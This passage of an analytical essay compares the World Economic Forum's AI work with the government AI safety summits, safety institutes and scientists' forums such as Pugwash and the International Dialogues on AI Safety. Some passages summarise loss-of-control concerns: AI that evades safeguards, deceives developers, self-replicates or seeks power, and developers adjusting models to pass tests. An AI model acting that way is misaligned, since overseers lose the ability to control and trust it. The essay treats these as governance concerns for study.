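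The shift could reflect what the companies in the alliance wanted, or a belief that governments had become more interested in growth than in regulation. Minutes of the alliance's meetings might show which mattered more. Either way, an official who joined in 2023 for help with regulation now belongs to a group whose stated purpose is to get more people using AI.

### What the alliance publishes

The alliance published its first three papers in January 2024, one for each area of work, with recommendations on building safe systems, using AI responsibly, and governing and regulating it. But the WEF promoted them mainly as a call for wider access. The main points of the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Calls for Inclusive Access to Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) include only one specific danger, which is that AI could create or widen digital divides. Li (2024), the WEF's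 head of AI, also presented the papers as a call to address the digital divide. The digital divide was also the WEF's subject in 2000, and companies that sell technology have an obvious interest in it.

A paper on regulating generative AI followed in October 2024. It was meant to help policymakers and regulators, according to Digital Watch's profile *World Economic Forum*, which seems to be the WEF's own account because it refers to the organisation as "we". In December 2024 the alliance published *Navigating the AI Frontier*, an introduction to AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with some independence. The paper is not about "frontier models", the term used in debates about catastrophic risk for the most capable models in existence. A report on how to evaluate and govern agents came out in November 2025.

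The profile describes these papers in terms of responsible use, safety and economic benefit, and does not mention catastrophic risk. Because the profile is only a summary, it is better evidence of what the WEF chose to emphasise than of everything the papers contain. The papers have no binding force, though governments could use their advice on regulation to write binding rules.

The alliance's list of publications gives a rough idea of its priorities in 2026. It includes seven reports from January to June. The table gives each report one main subject (adoption, jobs, energy, security, catastrophic risk or "other"), judged only from its title and subtitle.

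| Month | Report | What the subtitle adds | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | *Proof over Promise* | Use of AI by organisations in the MINDS programme | Adoption |
| January | *Rethinking AI Sovereignty* | Investment and competitiveness | Other |
| March | *Organizational Transformation in the Age of AI* | How organisations can get the most from AI | Adoption |
| May | *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* | "Digital embassies", which keep a state's data abroad under its own control | Other |
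| May | *AI Agents in Action* | Adopting, authorising and scaling up agents | Adoption |
| June | *Asia's Human-led AI Opportunity* | A framework for transformation | Adoption |
| June | *The AI-First Operating System* | New ways of running a business | Adoption |

Five of the seven reports are about adoption, and the other two are about national control of AI and its infrastructure. None is mainly about jobs, energy, security or catastrophic risk. Some of these classifications are debatable, since the report on Asia might be mostly about workers and *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* could count as a security report. But no title suggests that catastrophic risk is the main subject.

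The word "governance" has also disappeared from the titles. It appeared in two of the eight publications or series that the alliance listed for 2024 and 2025, and in none of those for the first half of 2026.

Seven titles are a small sample, and they come from only one of the WEF's programmes. The count leaves out the WEF's articles, its work on cybersecurity and employment, the Global Risks Report and the papers of the AGI council that Bengio co-chairs. Some of those deal directly with loss of control. A report on adoption can also contain useful safety advice, since deciding what an agent is authorised to do is part of preventing accidents. The count shows that the alliance concentrated on adoption in early 2026, but it does not show that the WEF as a whole ignored catastrophic risk.

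### Rwanda and the African summit

Rwanda's centre gave the WEF a part in AI policy outside the richest countries. In April 2025 the centre organised an African AI summit in Kigali with the WEF. Rwanda is small and has no large AI industry, and the WEF's network made it easier to attract companies and foreign officials. A Rwandan minister also sits on the WEF's board, so Rwanda could influence the WEF too.

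Such a meeting could correct an imbalance. Okolo and Raji argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) that Western countries and companies dominate the main frameworks for governing AI, and that most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America have had little part in writing them. Those countries then come under pressure to follow rules designed for places with different needs and stronger regulators.

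But AI was already on African governments' agenda before the summit. The African Union had endorsed a continental AI strategy nine months earlier, in July 2024, drawing on advice from dozens of experts in Africa. By July 2025 about 13 African countries, including Rwanda, had national strategies or draft policies. The WEF may have helped some governments find partners or money to carry out their plans.

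The African Union's strategy also shows that a focus on development does not have to come from the WEF or its partners. Okolo and Raji describe its four groups of risks: environmental damage, problems within AI systems such as bias, wider social harms such as unemployment, and threats to African values. None of them is mainly about mass death or loss of human control. A government with limited money and few AI experts may well put water supplies, jobs and access to the technology first, whatever it hears from a forum.

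### Rules for using AI and rules for building it

The procurement guidelines affected how officials buy and use AI. There is much weaker evidence that the WEF has influenced international rules on building or releasing powerful models.

According to Digital Watch's profile, the alliance engages with the EU's AI Act and with AI strategies in the United States, China and elsewhere, which could mean anything from attending a meeting to supplying a clause. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the alliance existed, so the alliance can't have originated it. It could have influenced later changes or the way officials apply the law, but showing this would require a dated submission and a matching change in the official text.

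The World Economic Forum sent its procurement toolkit to the US standards agency, NIST, when NIST asked for comments on its planned framework for managing AI risks. This proves only that NIST received the toolkit. Many other organisations were also advising NIST, and the framework is voluntary.

Purchasing rules can still have effects beyond government. The toolkit argued that governments are important customers, especially in a new market, and that their requirements could help set a baseline while the industry debated its own standards. A government could, for example, refuse to buy any model whose developer had not tested whether it could help make biological weapons. If several governments did the same, they would put pressure on companies that wanted their business.

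That would go considerably beyond what the guidelines do now. It would also leave out any company that could do without government customers, or that used a dangerous model internally without selling it. Governments have to write rules for those cases that apply to developers whether or not they sell to the state.

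## How governments brought catastrophic AI risk onto the agenda

In November 2023, the British government hosted at Bletchley Park the first meeting of governments on the dangers of the most powerful AI models. Scientists, advisers and the heads of three AI companies had brought the subject to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Their influence on him is a second route onto the agenda to compare with Davos.

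### From an open letter to Downing Street

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on extreme risks from technology, asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. No leading laboratory paused. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed both. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the statement.

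In April, before the second text came out, the British government set up a task force on advanced AI, modelled on its COVID-19 vaccine unit and backed by an initial £100 million. Matt Clifford helped design it. He was an entrepreneur with several government roles and was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies. He told TIME that governments had protocols for talking to each other, but "until last year they didn't have that for OpenAI and Anthropic".

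On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei at 10 Downing Street. According to the official record, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account, based partly on two people with knowledge of the meeting. After a polite conversation about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit in November, and each agreed to let British officials test new models before release.

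The dates don't quite fit, because the Center for AI Safety published its statement six days after the meeting. The three men may have signed it earlier, or TIME's sources may have confused two conversations. Either way, scientists and campaigners had publicly raised the danger before Sunak did, and the company heads' agreement with them probably made it harder for him to dismiss. The G7 had also just agreed that AI safety needed international work, so Sunak was not relying only on the companies.

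In June Sunak agreed with President Biden to host the summit, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). By late October he was warning in public of "even the risk that humanity could lose control of AI completely", which he called the most unlikely but extreme case (*Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans*).

### Did the WEF have a part?

The WEF was working on AI in the same months. In April 2023 it held the conference that led to its Presidio Recommendations, and in June it launched its AI Governance Alliance. But the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list of the governments and organisations that attended, includes the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety and not the WEF.

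The list has 27 governments, 7 multilateral organisations, 40 companies and related bodies, and 46 bodies from academia and civil society. Companies and independent experts were present in similar numbers, unlike at Davos, where business participants far outnumber researchers. The meeting was also much smaller than Davos. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that Clifford expected around 100 people.

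The WEF was also not one of the six official partners for public discussions before the summit. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement* lists the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution, the trade association techUK and the Founders Forum. The Founders Forum, a private network of technology entrepreneurs that holds invitation-only events, comes closest to an elite forum, but it joined after the government had chosen the subject.

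The WEF could still have had some indirect influence through companies that attended Bletchley. IBM, which helped to lead the WEF's alliance, was there, and so was Salesforce, whose chief executive is a WEF trustee. But the Downing Street meeting had shown that large technology companies did not need the WEF to gain access to the British government.

Two weeks after Bletchley, the WEF held its own AI governance summit in San Francisco for more than 200 people. The main conclusions in the World Economic Forum's *Global Leaders Advance Responsible AI Development at Governance Summit* (2023) concern open-source models, access to computing power and training, and compatible regulation. The announcement mentions the safety of the most advanced models only as something to weigh against innovation in the debate about open source, and it does not mention Bletchley.

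The governments at Bletchley wrote about "bridging the digital divide", a favourite WEF subject, but officials were already using that phrase before the Okinawa summit of 2000. The WEF therefore fails the tests of order and text on catastrophic risk. It also does badly on the test of alternatives, because the scientists and company heads had a more direct route to governments.

Bletchley shared one weakness with Davos, in that the host chose the guests. North Edinburgh News reported campaigners' protests that the government had shut out civil society. The list included 46 academic and civil society bodies, but most are universities and research institutes, and none is a trade union. In this respect a government summit is no more open than a business forum, though it has the advantage that its host can act on what it hears and can be voted out.

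### What four summits agreed

The Bletchley summit became the first of a series. South Korea and Britain held the second in Seoul in May 2024, France the third in Paris in February 2025, and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The table compares what governments signed at each.

| Summit | Who signed | Wording closest to catastrophic risk | What they promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, China and India | "serious, even catastrophic, harm", from misuse or loss of control | Shared research on the risks and national policies based on them |
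| Seoul | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU. China signed neither text | "severe risks" from help with chemical or biological weapons, and from AI that evades human oversight | To work with others on defining thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before Paris |
| Paris | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India but not the United States or Britain | Nothing comparable | Cooperation on access, work, energy use and trustworthy AI |
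| New Delhi | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia | "potential security aspects" | Voluntary platforms and guidelines |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) warns of intentional misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI that does not do what people want. The signatories agreed to build scientific evidence and testing tools and to meet again, but did not agree to restrict any model.

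The ministers in Seoul went into more detail. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) contains all three texts from that meeting. In one of them, the ministers described how a model might escape control by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They also planned to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them. A threshold could trigger action. For example, if officials agree beforehand that a model able to guide a novice through making a virus is too dangerous to release, they can test for that ability instead of arguing about danger in general.

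The Paris statement contained no such thresholds. According to Digital Watch Observatory's *AI Action Summit* (2025), participants came from more than 100 countries. The governments that signed it commended the earlier summits' work on safety, but the specific risk they promised to keep addressing was to information integrity.

Governments went further in the same direction in New Delhi. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, has seven main parts, on subjects such as skills, science and economic growth. It never uses the words "safety" or "risk", but uses "voluntary" ten times. The part on secure AI recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. The embassy's copy lists 89 endorsers and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91, perhaps because others joined later.

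By a rough count, 4 of the 10 paragraphs in the Bletchley text (40 per cent) are mainly about the risks of the most capable models, compared with 6 of 19 (32 per cent) in the Seoul ministers' statement and none in New Delhi. Someone else might classify a paragraph or two differently, but the share would still fall. The count doesn't measure how precise the wording is. The share was slightly smaller in Seoul, but the ministers there wrote about catastrophic risk more precisely than governments had at Bletchley, and precise wording is easier to turn into a rule.

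None of these texts deals with military AI. The Paris signatories noted that their summit, like the previous ones, covered only civil uses. Governments discuss military uses in a separate series of meetings, which the Netherlands started in 2023. The summits therefore left out the danger of automated nuclear warning systems, which the WEF's 2026 Global Risks Report covered fairly well.

### Crowded out, or making room for others?

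The emphasis began to change as soon as a second government helped host the summits. The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024) quoted the Korean side's plan to discuss "not only the risks posed by AI but also its positive aspects". The French organisers then added tracks on the future of work, innovation and culture. India, as host of the fourth summit, put development first.

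Some observers think the new subjects pushed safety aside. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, reported from Paris that discussions of AI risks had been "sidelined". Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, had warned shortly before Paris that the series might lose its focus. They argued that no other forum was devoted to the most capable systems, and that a wider scope would bring in many more technology companies and draw the summits into disputes such as how to regulate social media.

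Others object that the first summit's focus was too narrow. The think tank CSIS considers Bletchley a substantive contribution, but its *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* also notes that putting long-term risks first caused controversy. Okolo and Raji's work on the countries they call the "Global Majority" helps explain why many governments wanted a different focus. They report that only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet, and that the money, computing power and expertise needed to build advanced models are concentrated in a few countries. Governments in that position can improve schools and internet access but have little influence over how an American company trains its next model.

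The summits became more representative. Three African countries signed at Bletchley, and twelve endorsed the New Delhi text. Those governments now have a better claim to have shaped a document that may affect them, even if it imposes few obligations.

The larger number of participants explains why new subjects were added, but not why catastrophic risk was dropped. India, China, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria all signed the Bletchley text, which warned of catastrophic harm and also covered development and the digital divide. A seven-part declaration had room for a paragraph on loss of control if its drafters had wanted one.

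The change of government in Washington probably explains more. At the Paris summit the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration. Natorski attributes both refusals to the words "inclusive and sustainable", though the British government complained at the time that the text was too vague on global governance and did too little on national security. A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi text, in which every initiative is voluntary. That text leaves out "risk", which may have been one of the concessions that secured American support. Early drafts and the US delegation's comments on them would show whether it was.

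The WEF's alliance turned towards adoption over roughly the same period. The WEF and the summit hosts were probably responding to the same commercial and political pressures. The Korean, French and Indian governments all wanted AI industries of their own, which was reason enough to talk about growth. The alliance could still have influenced the summits, because it was already promoting wider access to AI four months before the one in Seoul.

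### What outlasted the summits

The declarations changed quickly, but some of what governments created around them has lasted longer. In November 2023 Sunak turned his task force into the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, including helping with biological, chemical or cyber attacks and escaping their developers' control. According to TIME, it had tested 16 models by January 2025, at least three of them before release.

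The institute depends on the companies' cooperation. British officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. The companies refused, and the officials dropped the request after finding they could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface. They did get the companies to promise not to log the tests, which made it harder for a company to adjust a model to pass them. The institute often keeps its results secret and cannot stop a company from releasing a model. TIME concluded that the institute had not yet proved that its tests made AI systems safer.

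In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to Fortune (2025), officials said that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, although it had earlier invited grant applications on such social harms. The change may have strengthened its work on catastrophic risk, even though the new name looked like a retreat from safety, because weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control now take up a larger share of a similar budget. The institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) shows that in late 2026 it was still testing models before their release.

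Other countries copied Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI). The United States announced its own institute at the same time as Britain, with about a tenth of the budget, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Leaders in Seoul agreed to connect these institutes in an international network, according to the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AISI reported that there were ten such institutes by its first anniversary.

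The International AI Safety Report also originated at the Bletchley summit. Bengio chairs it, and independent experts write it with advice from government nominees. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. In Seoul, leaders said they would use such assessments to "guide and align" their policies, "where appropriate". That is a weak promise, but governments requested the report and still support it. No one has shown comparable government backing for the WEF's risk ranking.

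Companies' commitments have had mixed success. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they set themselves. The agreement gives governments no power to punish companies that break it. Even so, Velasco and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on these commitments. The code helps companies comply with the AI Act, so part of the voluntary promise is now connected to binding law.

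Companies promised less about catastrophe in New Delhi. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes two voluntary commitments by Indian and global AI firms, one on sharing data about how people use AI and the other on testing models in more languages and settings. Both are useful, and tests in more languages can expose safeguards that work only in English, but neither limits what a company may build.

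The guest lists had changed too. The UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 18 companies and related bodies but only 9 bodies from academia and civil society. Companies had previously been slightly outnumbered by these groups but now outnumbered them two to one. Business had become more prominent even though the WEF was again absent.

### Who decides, and a plan to change it

Natorski's conclusion that "states continue to define the current landscape" of AI governance fits the summits. The British, Korean and French governments prepared the first three and decided case by case which outsiders to invite. Natorski found the same pattern at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries. Companies and campaigners helped with the early work on its AI treaty, but the governments then excluded them from the most sensitive stage of the negotiations at the request of the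 United States.

This finding rests mainly on public documents and Natorski's observation of meetings, with a few interviews. These sources are good evidence of who drafted the texts but weaker evidence of who had persuaded the drafters, and Natorski acknowledges that companies and experts may influence governments indirectly. The British government, for example, formally made all the decisions about Bletchley, but it did so after scientists had raised the alarm and an adviser had brought the company heads into the discussions.

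States have controlled the process at the UN even more tightly. In August 2025 the General Assembly decided to create a 40-member independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, which is due to meet for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. The panel is supposed to summarise research without telling governments what to do, and its remit excludes military uses. Its work overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, but it has a mandate from nearly every state, including many that took no part in the Bletchley summit.

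Velasco and colleagues proposed a way to keep both the focus and the wider membership. Their plan, which recirculated in January 2026, would split each summit in two:

- A core track on the governance of advanced AI, for countries that meet set criteria, such as having leading AI developers under their jurisdiction. The leading companies would join as members or observers.
- A broader track on AI in the public interest, with many more countries and an agenda set by the host.

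The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, so that no government could drop a subject just because it was hosting. A small permanent staff would track past promises, and officials would hold technical meetings between the annual summits. These arrangements might have preserved the Seoul plan for thresholds, which no one was responsible for once the next host took over.

The plan would also let the most powerful countries control the track where the important decisions are made. Okolo and Raji's criticism of Western-led AI frameworks would apply fairly strongly to the plan. Another problem is that companies with seats in the core track would help set the agenda for rules on their own products. Contributors to the proposal included Google DeepMind staff, Bengio and several Chinese scholars, though not all of them necessarily agreed with every recommendation.

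Switzerland plans to host the next summit in 2027 in Geneva, where the WEF has its headquarters, so the list of official partners will be a simple way to check whether the WEF has gained a place in the summit series.

### Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, the most important talks were taking place outside the summits. On 29 September, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

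In September, the United States also announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would fill part of the gap the summits had left, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement.

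Members of Congress have made three major AI proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. One would require official approval before a company released an advanced model. Governments did not agree to anything this strong at the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

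Two weeks before signing the accord, Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported, so it is unlikely that he signed because he had suddenly come to share the scientists' view. Pressure for legislation came partly from voters. In the November midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer judged that AI had decided few races, but that the Democrats' victory in both houses had made strong legislation much more likely.

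No elite forum is among these reported causes. The companies negotiated directly with the White House, much as three of them had with Sunak in 2023. To show that the WEF contributed, one would need to find a WEF proposal, dated before September, that reappears in the accord or in one of the bills.

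## Meetings of scientists as a comparison

Scientists helped bring catastrophic AI risk to governments' attention in 2023, and some also hold their own forums. These meetings are as selective as Davos and often more private, but the organisers choose participants mainly for their expertise, and companies don't buy memberships. Comparing them with the WEF may show whether expertise, money or access influences governments most. The best-studied example concerns nuclear weapons.

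### The Pugwash conferences

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto whose eleven signatories, including Albert Einstein, warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the human race and called on scientists to meet. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, which gave its name to the conferences that followed.

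A small committee of scientists decided whom to invite to the Pugwash conferences, often on the recommendation of earlier participants. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, call the organisation "avowedly elitist". Participants were supposed to come as individuals, but the Soviet and Chinese governments chose scientists they considered politically reliable, and briefed and debriefed them. Western governments distrusted the group at first, but people close to them, such as Henry Kissinger, later began to attend. The discussions were private, though the organisers published a statement after each conference (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*).

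Cyrus Eaton, a steel and railway magnate, paid for the first conference on condition that it took place at his lodge in Pugwash. His office also typed up the papers and sent the proceedings to heads of government. But Eaton was a friend of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and spoke to newspapers as if the conferences were his own. This embarrassed the American scientists, whose country was strongly anti-communist. In 1960 three of them said publicly that he had never had a say in the content and would fund no more events, according to *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020).

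Independence was hard to fund. The science academies of host countries paid for later conferences, but the American group was often close to insolvency. According to Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, the group estimated that it needed $50,000 for 1963, and in most years it made do with about half that. That $50,000 is about $410,000 in 2019 dollars, much less than a single top-tier partner reportedly pays the WEF each year.

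The scientists could drop Eaton because he was only one man. The WEF could also do without almost any single partner, but it can't risk offending most of them.

### The test ban and the "black box"

One obstacle to a nuclear test ban was that a country might secretly test underground, where an explosion can look like a small earthquake from far away. According to British Pugwash (2025), American and Russian scientists at a 1962 Pugwash meeting developed the idea of a "black box", a sealed set of instruments that would monitor tremors remotely. That December, Khrushchev offered in a letter to President Kennedy to accept a few such automatic stations on Soviet soil, and credited the idea to scientists at the Pugwash meeting in London. No head of government is known to have credited the WEF so directly with a proposal on AI.

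However, the treaty that the two governments signed in 1963 banned tests everywhere except underground, so it did not need the boxes. Pugwash therefore had a clearer influence on the negotiations than on the result. Public alarm about radioactive fallout also pushed governments towards a ban, and the two governments had other unofficial channels. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 to August 1963.

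### How an argument about missile defence reached Moscow

Anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, seem purely protective. In the early 1960s, American scientists came to believe that they could make both sides less safe, for two reasons:

- They would speed up the arms race. If one country could stop half of 1,000 incoming warheads, its rival could restore the original threat by building another 1,000.
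- They would make a crisis more dangerous. A country that struck first would destroy many of its rival's missiles on the ground, and its defences would then have to stop only the few that remained. Each side would have a reason to shoot before the other did.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argues that Pugwash scientists took this reasoning to Soviet leaders and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The treaty limited each country to two defended sites, later reduced to one, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. In a 2022 case study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum website, Rani tested Evangelista's evidence step by step.

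The evidence that American scientists persuaded Soviet ones is strong. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation seemed deeply sceptical of the American argument. Later that year, after more informal meetings, he was more sympathetic. Two Americans who had met him before and after attributed the change to those meetings. The Pugwash conferences had made such contacts possible, because when they began, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunities to discuss nuclear policy.

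It is harder to show what the Soviet scientists then told their leaders. They knew some of the leaders personally, but hardly any records of direct appeals survive. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) quotes a 1972 assessment from the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, a senior Soviet member of Pugwash. He listed six agreements, including the missile treaty, that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals. The assessment is more credible because he was drafting a report for the Soviet Academy of Sciences and not for the public, but he also had an interest in presenting his own work as a success.

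Even if the leaders heard the argument, they may not have needed it. They wanted an arms agreement with the United States, and American officials could have made the same case during the negotiations. Rani considers two explanations about equally likely. In one, Soviet leaders had already concluded that missile defence would not work, so they gave up little by limiting it. In the other, they still had hopes for the technology, and the scientists' warnings were crucial.

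In the United States, scientists had less privileged access and needed help from the public. The army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of big cities. Congress started listening to the scientists who opposed the system only after residents objected, as the physicist Frank von Hippel recounts in slides for Pugwash (2025).

### Expert communities and what historians dispute

Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) explains the missile treaty through the theory of epistemic communities, which are networks of recognised experts who share basic values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. These networks may be especially influential when leaders face a danger that nobody has experienced. There had never been a nuclear war between two nuclear powers, so leaders' expectations of one depended heavily on experts' theories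 and models. Leaders depend on experts in the same way when they consider an AI system escaping human control, because that has never happened either.

In Adler's account, American experts worked out the idea of arms control at home, and the US government adopted it as the basis for negotiations. The idea then spread to the Soviet Union. Adler describes Pugwash as a "switchboard" that connected people. The account fits the evidence on missile defence fairly well, since the Americans had their argument before they took it to the conferences. Pugwash does poorly on the test of order, but it may have mattered in another way, by giving Soviet scientists a version of the argument that they could trust.

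Historians disagree about how much Pugwash achieved. Evangelista wrote *Unarmed Forces* partly to challenge observers who thought such groups had negligible influence and gave the Reagan administration sole credit for ending the Cold War. According to Karnofsky's summary of a literature review, Mikhail Gorbachev told Joseph Rotblat, Pugwash's long-serving secretary general, that its scientists had been crucial in shaping his views. In their history of the organisation, however, Christiansen and Simonen (2025) call its impact on world politics "modest". Harsher critics have portrayed scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy.

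The evidence may never settle these disputes, because many nuclear records remain classified and Pugwash's leaders preferred to discuss sensitive matters in person or by telephone. Kraft and Sachse suggest that historians should focus less on influence in the narrow sense and more on Pugwash as a place where science met politics. That is reasonable for historians, but it leaves open whether such meetings change policy.

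### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the 2023 open letter on pausing AI, held two earlier meetings that helped make AI safety a respectable subject. The first was in Puerto Rico in January 2015, without journalists. It brought together academic researchers and people from AI companies, including Demis Hassabis, and led to an open letter with a list of research priorities. Elon Musk, who attended, then gave the institute $10 million. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, partly with money from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky co-founded.

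The Puerto Rico meeting therefore quickly and measurably changed what researchers worked on. It had no comparable effect on governments, most of which were not yet paying attention to the subject.

In January 2017 the institute held a larger meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975. The organisers surveyed participants on draft principles and kept only those that at least 90 per cent supported. One of the 23 final principles is that people should plan for catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Another is that AI systems that improve or copy themselves should be under strict controls. These principles are more specific about catastrophe than anything governments signed in New Delhi nine years later.

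In 2018 California's legislature passed a resolution endorsing the Asilomar principles. This counts as uptake, but the resolution created no duties for AI companies, and the principles didn't specify who should enforce them. The 90 per cent rule probably made it easier to agree on aims than on methods of enforcement.

### Chinese and Western scientists

The closest equivalent of Pugwash today is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the Safe AI Forum organises them, and participants have included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, as well as Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four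 meetings from 2023 to 2025. The table gives the main demands from each.

| Meeting | Main demands |
|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Registration of the most capable models; at least a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, 2024 | "Red lines" against AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, helps to build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its developers |
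| Venice, 2024 | Emergency preparedness, a framework in which developers show that their systems are safe, and independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Action on AI systems that pursue goals people did not intend, and international cooperation |

The scientists in Venice addressed their demands mainly to governments. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they also asked states to encourage AI safety institutes. Britain and several other countries had already set these up, so on that point the scientists were supporting existing official policy.

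No government is known to have adopted one of these demands and credited the dialogues. Some later government actions resemble the demands and may reflect the dialogues' influence. Two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers in Seoul warned of AI that deceives people or copies itself without permission. But AI companies and safety researchers had already been writing about these dangers, and Bengio was chairing the official scientific report prepared for the Seoul summit. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 resembles the emergency preparedness that the scientists had asked for in Venice, but the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 is a more obvious model.

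Singapore has tried combining a scientists' meeting with a government one. In 2025 it hosted a conference where more than 100 experts from 11 countries agreed on priorities for safety research, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on an OECD website. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) updates the list and has a section on assessing the risk of losing control. The work is more likely to continue because an official body is responsible for the text, but governments find it much easier to support research priorities than red lines.

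### Comparing them with the WEF

| | WEF | Pugwash | Puerto Rico and Asilomar | International Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Mainly large companies | One industrialist at first, then science academies, foundations and private donors | A charity with wealthy donors | A non-profit organiser; a private institute hosted the Venice meeting |
| Selection | WEF staff; companies usually pay to take part | A committee of scientists, though communist governments chose their own delegates | The charity | The organisers, who invite senior scientists |
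| Confidentiality | Public sessions and closed meetings | Private, with public statements | Partly private, with public letters and principles | Private, with public statements |
| Technical depth | Usually low | High | High | High |
| Access to heads of government | Direct | Indirect, and best in Moscow | Very little | Indirect, through well-known scientists |

All four select their participants and meet in private, so selection and privacy can't explain much of the difference in results. Private money doesn't explain it either, since wealthy individuals paid for some of the scientists' meetings. Pugwash differs from the WEF because its participants had the time and knowledge to change an expert's mind about a specific weapon. Persuading the head of the Soviet delegation took several conversations over months, which a four-day meeting on dozens of subjects rarely allows.

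Technical depth alone was not enough. The Asilomar participants had it, but few of them could take their conclusions to a president or prime minister. Pugwash did best in the Soviet Union, where respected scientists had unusual access to a small group of leaders who could act without winning over a legislature. The WEF has better access than any of the scientists' meetings, so it could probably have more influence on AI safety if it brought ministers a detailed technical proposal and kept promoting it for years.

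### The scientists are unrepresentative too

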